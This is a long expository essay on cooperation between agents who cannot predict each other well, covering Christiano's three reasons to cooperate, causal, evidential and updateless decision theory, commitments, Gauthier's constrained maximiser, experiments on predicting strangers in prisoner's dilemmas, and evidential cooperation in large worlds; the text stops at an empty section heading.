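# Cooperation through commitment and reciprocity when agents cannot predict each other well

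## The problem of cooperating with someone whose choice you cannot foresee

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does, but both do better if both help than if both refuse. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment on it in early 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells that gives the game its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simpler example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Each must decide whether to give a cap away. Each is better off keeping it, whatever the other does, yet both would rather swap than stay as they are.

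People regularly manage to exchange goods because they can talk first, hand over both goods at once, trade again later or go to court. The dilemma arises when they can do none of these things and neither can predict what the other will decide.

### Two civilisations that meet once

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built such a case in his post *Three reasons to cooperate*. Our civilisation sees another through a wormhole. The two have never met before and will never meet again after today. One person from each side plays a single round of a game in which each player can either cooperate, accepting a 1% risk of dying, or defect, which avoids that risk but exposes the other player to a 2% risk instead.

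A player who cooperates therefore lowers her own chance of survival by c = 1 percentage point and raises the other player's by b = 2. The table shows one player's risk of death in each case and, in brackets, how many points of survival she gains or loses compared with when both defect.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 1% (+1) | about 3% (−1) |
| **She defects** | 0% (+2) | 2% (0) |

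If the other player cooperates, she gets +2 by defecting and +1 by cooperating. If the other player defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, defecting leaves her one point better off. Bill and Rose face the same payoffs if each values the other's cap at exactly twice their own.

She needs to know only her own payoffs to follow this argument for defecting, so ignorance about the other player doesn't weaken it. To argue for cooperating, she needs some view of what the other player will do. Christiano thinks it fairly robust that a player should cooperate once the benefit is large enough relative to what the player gives up, so he treats the question as one of quantity and keeps the ratio at two.

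The usual remedies depend on later encounters. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) distinguishes direct reciprocity, which arises when the same players meet repeatedly, from indirect reciprocity, which arises when others observe a single encounter. Rossetti (2024) explains that direct reciprocity sustains cooperation when the future benefits are valuable enough. The wormhole players have no second round in which to reward or punish each other, and no later partner who will have watched them play. A player's own people might admire her for cooperating, but their approval would only change her payoffs, without giving the other side a reason to respond.

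Letting one player move after the other does not help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could help the other bring in the harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens first has no reason to return the favour once his own is in. His neighbour foresees this and leaves him to work alone. He does the same to his neighbour the next day, and in Hume's words both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". They fail to cooperate even though one farmer predicts the other's choice perfectly and the other sees his neighbour's choice before making his own. Accurate prediction leads to cooperation only if the party making the prediction would answer cooperation with cooperation.

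### Kindness, similarity and reciprocity

Christiano gives three reasons why a player might cooperate anyway. The first is kindness, meaning that she cares whether the other player lives. If she values the other's survival at a fraction K of her own, she loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2K, so kindness alone is enough reason to cooperate when K exceeds one half. Most textbook examples implicitly involve some kindness. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that people cannot simply switch off sympathy and fairness when they imagine a confederate in a cell, so they do not really prefer to defect against someone who cooperates. The payoffs are easier to take at face value when the other player is an alien on the far side of a wormhole.

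The second reason is similarity. If two players know they think alike, the reasoning that leads one to cooperate will probably lead the other to cooperate too, so each can treat her own cooperation as evidence of the other's. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality, and Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends it to civilisations in distant parts of a very large universe. Christiano measures the strength of the link by how much more likely one player is to cooperate if the other cooperates than if the other defects. Between strangers from different worlds, the link may be tiny. They have something in common, since both have spent a day deciding how nice to be to an alien, but much of the link disappears once a player has other evidence, such as from watching other people play the same game.

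Reciprocity requires the other player to understand her well enough to predict her, and to follow a rule such as "I cooperate only with people who I predict will cooperate with me", but the players need not be alike. Christiano compares this with buying a toaster. The seller has a policy of handing it over for a dollar because he expects to get the dollar only if he has that policy. Such a bargain is easiest to make when the two parties can talk. If they can only reason about each other, they can attempt the same bargain with predictions in place of payment, but it is then only as good as the predictions. R stands for how much more likely the other player is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects, as a result of predicting her.

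Christiano's post used the word "correlation" for similarity, and readers asked whether reciprocity was just one kind of correlation. In a reply, he agreed that "similarity" would have been the better word, and he treats neither similarity nor reciprocity as a special case of the other. In his example, Alice's and Bob's choices may go together through similarity, because the same sort of process produced both of them or because they run similar algorithms. Their choices may also go together through reciprocity, because Alice is more likely to cooperate if Bob does. In that case her choice depends on her model of Bob, which she built to resemble him.

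One reader doubted that the distinction was so sharp. People may be kind because their ancestors kept meeting kind people, and such an inherited habit already contains a rough prediction about strangers. Christiano answered that meeting kind people does not by itself explain why anyone should be kind back. The explanation needs something more, such as that those people were kind only under certain conditions and that one learned to be kind under the same conditions. He classes this fuller explanation as reciprocity, since the link comes from pressure to predict when others will be kind. His answer seems right for this example, though it makes the distinction depend on how a disposition arose, which an outsider may be unable to find out. The practical difference is clearer for a party deciding what to do, since better knowledge of the other side can strengthen reciprocity between two very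 different minds but cannot make them similar.

To a first approximation the three reasons add up. A player should cooperate if

kindness + similarity + R > ½,

where one half is the cost divided by the benefit. With kindness at 0.2 and similarity at 0.05, an R of 0.3 would be enough, although none of the three would be enough alone. Christiano calls the sum a simplification, because she ought to be reciprocating too, cooperating only if she predicts that the other will. He also offers the whole analysis as rough, with a good chance that its basic picture is wrong.

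### Which decision theories count a prediction as a reason

Kindness is a reason to cooperate under any theory of rational choice. The other two reasons are contested, because her choice does not cause the other player to do anything in either case.

*Causal decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected results, counting only what the act would cause. The other player's prediction is already made or is out of her reach, so she assigns the same probability, q, to the other's cooperating whether she cooperates or defects. Cooperating is then worth 2q − 1 and defecting 2q, so defecting is better by one point whatever q is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* draws this conclusion even for psychological twins, where cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign of what the twin will do but does not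 influence it. Christiano allows one exception, when the other side predicts her by running a detailed simulation. She may then be the simulated copy herself, in which case her choice helps cause the prediction.

*Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. To apply it, she needs the probability p that the other agent cooperates given that she does, and the probability q that the other cooperates given that she defects. Her expected payoff is 2p − 1 if she cooperates and 2q if she defects, so she should cooperate when p − q is greater than one half. Similarity and reciprocity both widen this gap, so a more accurate prediction gives her a stronger reason to cooperate.

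Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy that looks best from the beliefs she held before learning her particular situation. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first set it out for a computer program deciding what to output. The program evaluates each possible answer by what would follow if its decision procedure gave that answer, including the effects inside any predictor that had worked out the procedure. So here too, a prediction of the agent's choice counts as a reason, to the extent that it depends on her policy.

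In an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Christiano separated the question of whether to count evidence or only causes from the question of whether to choose before or after updating on one's situation. These theories therefore differ in two ways and don't fit on a single scale from conventional to exotic. The updateless agent in his post is an evidential one.

A causal theorist who defects in the wormhole may still wish she had arranged in advance to cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand. The causal theorist takes both, but the Stanford entry on causal decision theory accepts that she could rationally have cultivated a disposition beforehand to take only one, because doing so causes a favourable prediction. For the same reason, arranging in advance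 to cooperate can be sensible even for someone who will see no reason to cooperate when the time comes.

### What makes something a commitment

A commitment is an arrangement made in advance that removes a later option or attaches a penalty large enough to deter an agent from taking it. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In the wormhole game, a player gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so a guaranteed penalty of more than one point for defecting would be enough to make cooperation the better choice.

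An intention does neither of these things. Suppose the other side could see that she means to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why they should expect her to carry out that intention if she would gain by ignoring it. They can see what she plans now, but she can still change the plan. The entry suggests that transparent agents would do better if they could form irrevocable "action protocols" than if they always followed the intentions they had when they acted.

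An unenforced promise states an intention without changing the payoffs. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he expects to be paid there. The man would gladly promise to pay, but once he is in town, he has what he wanted and gains nothing by paying. A driver who can read him foresees this and leaves him behind. If breaking his word would bring a heavy legal penalty or severe guilt, his promise is enforced and works as a commitment.

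Christiano's rule of thumb, from the same interview, falls in between. It is to weigh both the direct consequences of a decision and the consequences of other people having expected it. For example, someone deciding whether to reveal a secret should remember that nobody would have told her if they had expected her to reveal it. A person who reliably follows this rule is easier to trust, but she can still drop it, and a stranger who meets her once has little way of knowing whether she will.

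Flood and Dresher were studying games in which players cannot make binding agreements, so a player who can bind herself is in a slightly different game. Her ability to bind herself is also separate from how she reasons. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne constructed cases in which standard decision theory leads agents who cannot bind themselves into disastrous sequences of choices, and argued that such disasters do not count against the theory. Meacham (2009) rejects that defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. On either view, these agents would be better off if they could bind themselves.

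### Committing to a trade

Christiano doubts that reciprocity alone would affect players' behavior much unless they could reason about each other far better than people can today. He adds that commitments would change this. Parties able to make them might naturally commit to a trade-like policy of cooperating only in return for cooperation or a matching commitment. They could then cooperate with others who had made similar commitments, because predicting each other would be easier.

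The other party now has to find out whether a commitment exists and what its terms are, rather than predict the outcome of a day of private deliberation. The condition in the policy matters as much as the binding, because if a player committed to cooperate unconditionally, she would be perfectly predictable, and the other side would defect against her and collect its two points.

Christiano does not develop the idea further. He says at the start of his post that he will not discuss incentives to commit in advance, though he thinks they are important. A party that wanted to act on his suggestion would have to take several steps.

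1. Estimate how well each side can predict the other's uncommitted choice, and whether reciprocity already works at that level.
2. Find out how much cooperation kindness and similarity can support alongside weak predictions, with no commitment at all.
3. Compare the gain from a commitment with the cost of arranging it. Mutual cooperation is worth only one point more to each player than mutual defection, so an expensive arrangement can use up everything it wins.
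4. Write the policy, including what counts as a matching commitment and what happens when the other side has made none.
5. Let the other side see the commitment and check it before making its own choice.
6. Agree on terms if both sides have bound themselves to policies that do not fit together.
7. Decide what to do if no one can observe the commitment, and in particular whether to follow the policy one would have chosen to be bound by.

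## Working out how much prediction is needed and how much there is

The payoffs determine how large R must be for cooperating to be worthwhile. The value of R between two parties has to be estimated from evidence, most of which comes from experiments in which people talked to strangers, played a prisoner's dilemma with them and predicted the strangers' choices.

### The accuracy that reciprocity requires

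Suppose the other party is a full reciprocator, meaning that it cooperates whenever it predicts that she will cooperate and defects whenever it predicts that she will defect. Suppose also that it predicts correctly with probability p, whichever she does. If she cooperates, it foresees this and cooperates with probability p. If she defects, it cooperates only by mistake, with probability 1 − p. R is the difference between these probabilities:

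R = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

R is zero for a predictor who tosses a coin (p = 0.5) and one for a perfect predictor.

She expects bp − c if she cooperates and b(1 − p) if she defects. Cooperating is better when b(2p − 1) is greater than c, or in other words when

R > c/b.

In the running example, the threshold is again one half, so p must exceed 0.75. At exactly 0.75, she expects half a point either way. At 0.9, she expects 0.8 points by cooperating and 0.2 by defecting. At 0.6, she expects 0.2 by cooperating and 0.8 by defecting. The threshold depends heavily on the ratio of benefit to cost.

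| Benefit divided by cost | R must exceed | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.909 | about 0.955 |
| 2 (running example) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

If help is worth ten times what the giver gives up to provide it, predictions only slightly better than a coin flip are enough for cooperation, but if it is worth barely more, they must almost always be right. A party with some choice over what to exchange should therefore look first for help that takes little to give and is worth a lot to the recipient, since this may be easier than improving anyone's predictions.

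These thresholds assume that the other party is certain to reciprocate. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it acts in the same way whatever it predicts. Then

R = r(2p − 1).

With r = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.4, which is too low to give her enough reason to cooperate in the running example. An accuracy of 0.9 would be more than enough if the other party were certain to reciprocate, but otherwise r must exceed 0.625 at that accuracy. Even with a perfect predictor, she has enough reason to cooperate only if it is more likely than not to be a reciprocator. Someone who cooperates with everybody adds nothing to R, because she gets the benefit from them even if she defects.

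### Allowing for two kinds of error

Real predictors seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. Let h be the probability that the other party predicts cooperation when she is going to cooperate, and f the probability that it predicts cooperation when she is going to defect. Against a full reciprocator R is then h − f, and she should cooperate when

h − f > c/b.

If a share r of agents are reciprocators, the left-hand side becomes r(h − f). Setting h = p and f = 1 − p gives the earlier formula.

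A predictor can be right most of the time even when this gap is small or zero. Suppose three quarters of a population cooperate and a predictor predicts that everybody will. It is right 75% of the time, but h and f are both one, so the gap is zero and nobody has any reason to cooperate with it. Or suppose that 80% of people cooperate, and that a predictor predicts cooperation for 95% of the cooperators and 50% of the defectors. It is right 86% of the time, but the gap is only 0.45, which is too small in the running example.

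### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The reciprocator's motives need explaining, because a reciprocator who has correctly predicted the other party's cooperation gets two points by defecting and only one by cooperating. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent would nevertheless become a reciprocator of a kind.

Gauthier was answering the Fool, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who doubts that it is reasonable to keep an agreement when breaking it pays better. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) explains that Hobbes answered the Fool politically, by arguing that society needs a powerful sovereign to enforce agreements. Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which reasoning about their own interests leads people to accept the limits an agreement sets. In the terms used here, Hobbes relied on commitment, while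 Gauthier relied on a disposition that other people can recognise.

Gauthier's *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for her given what others do, so she defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. His *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she recognises as constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps: first, it is rational for an agent to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings her the most utility she can practically attain when dealing with similar people; second, once she has the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it.

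If people were transparent, everyone could see everyone else's disposition. Constrained maximisers would get one point from each other and nothing from straightforward maximisers, who would get nothing from anyone. Gauthier thought it more realistic to treat people as *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. His condition for translucent people compares two probabilities: that constrained maximisers will recognise each other and cooperate, and that a constrained maximiser will mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of her own kind and lose by it.

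In the running example, let r now be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, h the probability that a constrained maximiser recognises another, and f the probability that she mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one.

- When she meets another constrained maximiser, each cooperates with probability h. She gains 2h on average from the other's help and spends h on her own, which leaves her with h.
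- When she meets a straightforward maximiser, she loses one point with probability f.
- A straightforward maximiser gains two points whenever a constrained maximiser makes this mistake about him.

A constrained maximiser therefore expects rh − (1 − r)f from an encounter, and a straightforward maximiser expects 2rf. The constrained disposition does better when

h/f > 1 + 1/r.

If everyone else is a constrained maximiser, she must recognise her own kind more than twice as often as she makes the harmful mistake. The ratio must exceed three if half of them are, and eleven if only one in ten is.

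A conditional cooperator can manage with less accurate prediction than someone who must decide without being able to read her partner. If h = 0.8, f = 0.2 and r = 0.5, cooperating rather than defecting raises the chance of receiving help by r(h − f) = 0.3, which is worth 0.6 points. Someone who always cooperated would give up a full point for this gain. The conditional cooperator gains the same 0.6 points but gives up a point only in the half of her encounters where she thinks she recognises another conditional cooperator. She therefore gives up 0.5 points on average and comes out 0.1 points ahead.

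Critics attacked the argument even where recognition is perfect. Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two arguments about transparent agents that Gauthier had compared. Gauthier endorsed an argument that constrained maximisers do better. He rejected an argument that straightforward maximisers do better, because transparent people would not treat the two dispositions alike. Sobel criticises the endorsed argument as Gauthier stated it and restores nearly all the force of the rejected one. A simpler difficulty arises when two constrained maximisers recognise each other. Each will cooperate if the other will, but they can satisfy that rule by both cooperating or by both defecting, so they need something else to determine which they do.

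Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation and discussing the limits on the probabilities that measure translucency. Franssen then objects that the argument works only for a single agent who joins a population of people who simply follow rules, because that agent can treat r as given. Two rational agents who confront each other cannot do this, since each is still choosing a disposition. He concludes that both will choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

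With the probabilities used above, h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, each party expects 0.8 if both choose the constrained disposition. If only one does, she expects to lose 0.2 while the other gains 0.4, and if both choose the straightforward disposition, both get nothing. So each should choose whichever disposition the other will choose. A party who is unsure should choose the constrained disposition only if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, because each side is willing to do its part if it can be sure of the other.

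Gauthier defended his 1986 theory for some years, but by 1993, the year before Franssen's article, he had abandoned several of its key points, and he then stopped defending it. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and that a theory of rational cooperation has to solve an assurance game, which involves intentions, plans and trust. By 2013 he had replaced constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto optimisation. By moving to an assurance game, Gauthier seems to concede much of Franssen's point, because a party in such a game needs grounds for expecting the other to cooperate before she does so herself, and the other's disposition gives her those grounds only if she can detect it.

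### How well people predict strangers

Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested this kind of detection in 1993. Ninety-nine students who had not met before talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Each student then played against each of the other two and predicted their choices. A player got $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. These are the running example's payoffs with a dollar added to each. The students' predictions were better than chance.

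Two later experiments with the same ratio of benefit to cost found the same thing. In Brosig (2002), 143 participants each talked one-on-one with several partners for ten minutes at a time. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) had 158 strangers talk in pairs for ten minutes and found that people who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to do so than people who showed contempt.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, in *We can see inside*, added three studies of their own.

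- Study 1 began as a pilot, with 60 participants who talked for 25 minutes in groups of three or four.
- Study 2 followed the 1993 design more closely after the first study had failed to reproduce its result. It had 84 participants in groups of three, who talked for 30 minutes.
- Study 3 had 158 participants in pairs or groups of three, who talked for 10 to 20 minutes. The players learned each other's choices afterwards.

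In all six experiments the participants knew about the game before they talked, so anyone planning to defect had a reason to appear cooperative. The analysis left out participants who openly said they would defect. Their partners had always believed them, so including these cases would have made people's predictions look more accurate.

Sparks and colleagues measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a partner predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates divided by the odds that a partner predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of one means that predictions are no better than chance. The same ratio can go with different values of h and f, but it does limit the gap between them. The gap is largest when both errors are equally common, and for an odds ratio Q it is then

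(√Q − 1) / (√Q + 1).

The table applies this formula to each published estimate and to the upper end of its 95% confidence interval.

| Data | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Largest gap, h − f | Largest gap at the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) | none | 0.14 |
| Study 2 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Study 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Brosig, reanalysed | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) | 0.23 | 0.33 |
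| All six combined | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) | 0.19 | 0.31 |

A gap of one half requires an odds ratio of at least nine. The combined estimate is less than a quarter of that, and the top of its interval is also well below nine. Only the top of the interval for study 3 corresponds to a gap above one half, and the payoffs in that study were less favourable than in the running example. Mutual cooperation paid $2.25, mutual defection $1.50, and a lone defector $4, so the gap there had to exceed about two thirds.

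On average, people have some ability to predict strangers, but too little for reciprocity alone to justify cooperating at a ratio of two. The six results varied more than chance would explain, and study 1, which used the largest groups, found no ability. Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that people predict better when they have had more of each other's attention.

At a ratio of ten, the gap needs to exceed only 0.1. The combined result could be enough, depending on how often people predict cooperation, and participants in these studies predicted it too often. If partners expect cooperation from 85% of those who go on to cooperate, an odds ratio of 2.19 means they also expect it from about 72% of those who defect, a gap of 0.13. If they expect it from 90% of cooperators, the gap falls just below 0.1.

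Gauthier's condition is also hard to meet at this level of accuracy, if people recognise dispositions about as well as they predict choices. The ratio h/f is always lower than the odds ratio when predictions are better than chance. With an odds ratio of 2.19, constrained maximisers would benefit from their disposition only if they made up more than 84% of the population. Even if everyone were a constrained maximiser, they would benefit only if they were so wary that they recognised each other less than one time in six.

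### The dispute over announced games

In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) told participants about the game only after they had talked. They recruited 105 students for a study of small talk, checked that they had not met, and had them talk for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three. Each student then had $3 for each partner and could either keep it or transfer it to that partner. The experimenters doubled the money if the student transferred it, so the benefit was again twice the cost. After choosing, the students guessed what their partners had done and earned a dollar for each correct guess.

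The guessers did no better than chance. They were right in 109 of 206 guesses, and chance alone would have produced about 108. The gap is the accuracy above chance divided by 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of people who cooperate. Here q was about 0.66, so the gap was about 0.01.

The students seem to have based their guesses on their own choices. In 87% of cases, they expected a partner to make the same choice they had made toward that partner. Manson and colleagues suggest that the students may have wanted to justify their choices, or may have assumed that others were like themselves. A guess made this way adds nothing to R, because it follows from the predictor's own choice and has little to do with the partner's. Earlier designs may have avoided this problem, since at least Reed and colleagues asked for predictions before the participants chose.

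Seventy other people watched a video of one of the conversations without knowing that a game would follow, and then guessed the choices. They did slightly better, with 228 of 409 guesses correct, compared with about 210 expected by chance. That is a gap of about 0.1, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. All the improvement came from viewers watching people of the opposite sex. Another 35 viewers knew about the game before watching, and they did not guess significantly better than chance.

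Each group of researchers thinks its own design is closer to real life. Manson and colleagues argue that strangers usually meet before either knows that they might later cooperate. If an experimenter announces the game first, people who may discuss it have to detect lies, and people who may not discuss it have an awkward conversation. Sparks and colleagues reply that people negotiate much of their cooperation explicitly, so a useful test has to give defectors a reason to hide their intentions. They also suggest that people in casual conversation may form accurate impressions of things that matter more to them at the time than cooperativeness.

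For a party deciding whether to cooperate in a known dilemma, the announced games are the better comparison, because both sides know what is at stake and each may already be forming an intention that the other could detect. But the participants were students at the same university who had talked face to face for at least ten minutes. Two strangers with less contact or less in common will probably predict each other less accurately.

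Contact may even mislead them. In the experiments in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, people could accept or reject partners, and they rejected those who intended to cooperate more often than those who intended to defect. The researchers had expected random errors. If a reciprocator judged people this way, f would be larger than h and R would be negative, so a party who cooperated would be less likely to receive cooperation in return. Manson and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. After they controlled for the guesser's own choice, students were more likely to expect cooperation from partners who scored higher for psychopathic traits such as callousness and manipulation.

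### Why accuracy across a population can overstate R

The gaps calculated so far compare different people, measuring how much more often partners expect cooperation from those who cooperate than from those who defect. R compares two choices by the same person, given everything she already knows about herself, and it can be much smaller.

In a hypothetical population, half the people have a warm manner and half have a cold one. Warm people cooperate 80% of the time and cold people 20% of the time. A predictor that goes only by manner expects warm people to cooperate and cold people to defect, and it is right 80% of the time. It expects cooperation from 80% of cooperators and 20% of defectors, so the gap is 0.6, which is above the threshold of one half.

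A warm person who knows she is warm can work out that the predictor will expect her to cooperate whatever she does, so R is zero for her and she does better by defecting. A cold person is in the same position, because the predictor will expect him to defect whatever he does. Although the predictor is right about four people in five, it gives none of them a reason to cooperate.

R is above zero only if the predictor detects something that varies with the choice after allowing for what the chooser already knows. If the predictor perceived the actual choice in one encounter out of ten and otherwise judged by the chooser's manner, R would be 0.1 for everyone, but an experimenter would measure a gap of 0.64.

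The small-talk experiment gives some idea of how large the fixed part may be. Over 90% of the students made the same choice towards both partners, which suggests that their choices depended mostly on things outside the conversation. Students who had grown up in wealthier areas cooperated more. Other research has found that people can judge a stranger's social and economic status from briefly watching how they behave, so a perceptive partner might have used this clue to predict better than chance, though the students did not. But a student already knows where she grew up, and cooperating does not change it.

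Christiano raised the same doubt in the comments on his post. He thought R could not be close to one, because the other party bases much of its estimate on things like his past behaviour and its experience with similar agents, and only part on the decision he is still unsure about.

One commenter thought that Christiano underestimated people. The commenter was confident that he could predict which of his friends would cooperate in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and said he made many decisions of roughly this kind every week. He asked people how they reason about such situations and assumed they would do what they described. In his experience, people answer fairly honestly and these predictions are highly accurate.

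The little evidence about acquaintances is mixed. Sparks and colleagues found that the few participants in Brosig's study who already knew each other predicted correctly every time. In their own study 1, acquainted participants, again few in number, were right 70% of the time, slightly less than the 74.5% expected by chance. The commenter may well be right about his friends. But friends also care about each other and expect to meet again, and both make cooperation easier to predict without making any one prediction depend more on what the friend actually chooses.

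His method also has the same weakness as any stated intention. If a friend decides to make an exception today, his prediction does not change. What she told him therefore gives her a reason to cooperate only if something commits her to it.

How much of the population gap she can count also depends on her decision theory. An evidential agent takes everything she has learned about herself as given before asking what her choice would indicate, and Christiano thought it fairly clear that R is far below one for her. An updateless agent may treat some of those facts as still open. Christiano found this case much less clear and was willing to entertain an R above one half. The difference matters for his argument that weak predictions can support cooperation when pooled across everyone who looks the same to the predictor.

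## What weak prediction can support without commitment

A party that knows little about a player cannot tell her apart from many other people, so her decision should slightly change what the party expects from all of them. In *Three reasons to cooperate*, Christiano argues that even this small effect can be reason enough to cooperate if the player cares about those other people. A separate argument, from work on laboratory games, concerns players who believe a partner might notice them switching from cooperation to defection.

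### Pooling the prediction over everyone who looks alike

Suppose the other party can tell only that she tends to overthink things. Let S be the set of players who fit that description, including her. Each of them plays a separate wormhole game against a party that is likelier to cooperate the more it expects cooperation. Two quantities describe how she stands towards each member of S:

- C is how much likelier that member is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects.
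- K is how much she values a point of survival for that member, compared with a point for herself.

Both equal one for herself. Writing E for an average over S, Christiano's argument runs as follows.

1. If she cooperates, she should expect the share of S that cooperates to be higher by E[C].
2. The other parties cannot tell the members of S apart. If their beliefs about S are right on average, their estimate for every member is also higher by E[C].
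3. They reciprocate, so each member becomes likelier by E[C] to receive the benefit b. Per member of S, she values this at b × E[C] × E[K].
4. Only members who cooperate pay the cost c, so the extra cost falls mostly on those with a high C. Per member, she values it at c × E[CK].

She should cooperate if the benefit exceeds the cost, or in other words when

E[CK] / (E[C] × E[K]) < b/c.

The ratio on the left is one if C and K are unrelated. It is higher if the people whose choices go with hers are also the people she cares about most. In the running example it must be below two. (Christiano's own summary puts the limit at 0.5, but the costs and benefits he lists give two.)

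A selfish player in a set of 1,000 should defect if her choice gives no evidence about anyone else's. C and K are one for herself and zero for the other 999, so E[C], E[K] and E[CK] are all 1/1,000 and the ratio is 1,000. A direct calculation gives the same answer, because cooperating loses her one point and raises her chance of receiving two points by a thousandth, which is worth 0.002 points.

Now suppose she values every member of S as much as herself, while her choice is still no evidence of theirs. E[K] becomes one and the ratio falls to one, so she should cooperate. She still gives up one point, but now 1,000 people each gain 0.002 points, for a total of two. Because she cares equally about everyone who gains, it no longer matters to her how thinly the gain is spread.

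She does not need to care about the party she is playing against or resemble it, and K does not have to be affection. One commenter pointed out that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could have the same kind of reason to cooperate. Christiano agreed that such a machine only needs to care about what happens to other agents, who might be other paperclip makers.

Most people fall between these two cases. They value strangers somewhat and are slightly similar to them. In the table, the set still has 1,000 members, and the other 999 have the same C and the same K.

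| C for each other member | Others likely to cooperate along with her | K must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | about 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | about 10 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | about 100 | 0.008 |

With no similarity, she must value the others half as much as herself, the same threshold as for kindness alone towards an opponent. But if each of them is even one percentage point more likely to cooperate when she does, valuing them a twelfth as much as herself is enough. Similarity and kindness therefore strengthen each other here, whereas in the simple sum of kindness, similarity and R they only add up.

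### The large-world version

Christiano first makes this calculation without any predictor. He imagines a universe so large that the wormhole game is played many times, between players who have never heard of each other. If a player cooperates, that is evidence that many players who think like her also cooperate, which benefits their opponents. This is a form of *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Oesterheld set out in 2017. The condition is the same, except that the averages are over all players rather than over S.

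The size of the universe matters because the averages include her. In a small universe where C and K are usually close to zero, she is the main person she cares about and the main person whose choice is correlated with hers, so the ratio is high. In a large universe, her own contribution to the averages is negligible. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein 2023) finds the same thing in a formal bargaining model. When there are many players, each can ignore what she produces for herself in her own universe. She compares what she gains from agents with other values against what she loses when agents with her own values compromise, and weights each by how common she thinks those agents are.

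Weak links between agents' choices can therefore be enough for cooperation, though Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example where they are too weak for a deal between just two people. Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants staples. Alice can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip, while Bob can make one paperclip with the resources needed for one staple. Each thinks that cooperating makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Their deal would work only if the product of their influence on each other and their efficiency at helping each other exceeded one, but it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06.

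If there are vast numbers of Alices and Bobs, an Alice's main loss from cooperating is the paperclips that other Alices may also give up, rather than her own. She thinks her cooperating makes each of them 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The Bobs are in the same position. The condition for a deal now involves dividing by the influence within each group, which gives 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If every influence were a hundredth as strong, the result would still be 1.5.

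The calculation requires the Alices and Bobs to know these numbers and to know that the others know them. Finnveden asks whether it would still work if everyone were making wild guesses about each other's beliefs. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes the related objection that we know so little about the values of the agents whose decisions are correlated with ours that acting on ECL is more likely to harm our own aims than to produce gains from trade. This objection applies less to the wormhole game, since nearly any player would rather survive. But a player still has to estimate whether the people who think like her are also the ones whose survival she values most.

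A predictor that knows a little about her can make this estimate more favourable. Suppose 1% of all players overthink things. For them, C is 0.1 and K is 0.5, because overthinking has shaped both how they decide and what they value. For everyone else, C is 0.001 and K is 0.05. Averaged over the whole population, the ratio is about five, so she should defect. If the other party can see that she overthinks, S contains only overthinkers, so C and K no longer vary within it. The ratio then falls to about one, and she should cooperate. Christiano expects this effect to be large for people with impartial values. The effect is small for a selfish player, since she cares only about herself whatever the other party knows about her type.

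### Whether the predictor's beliefs follow the truth

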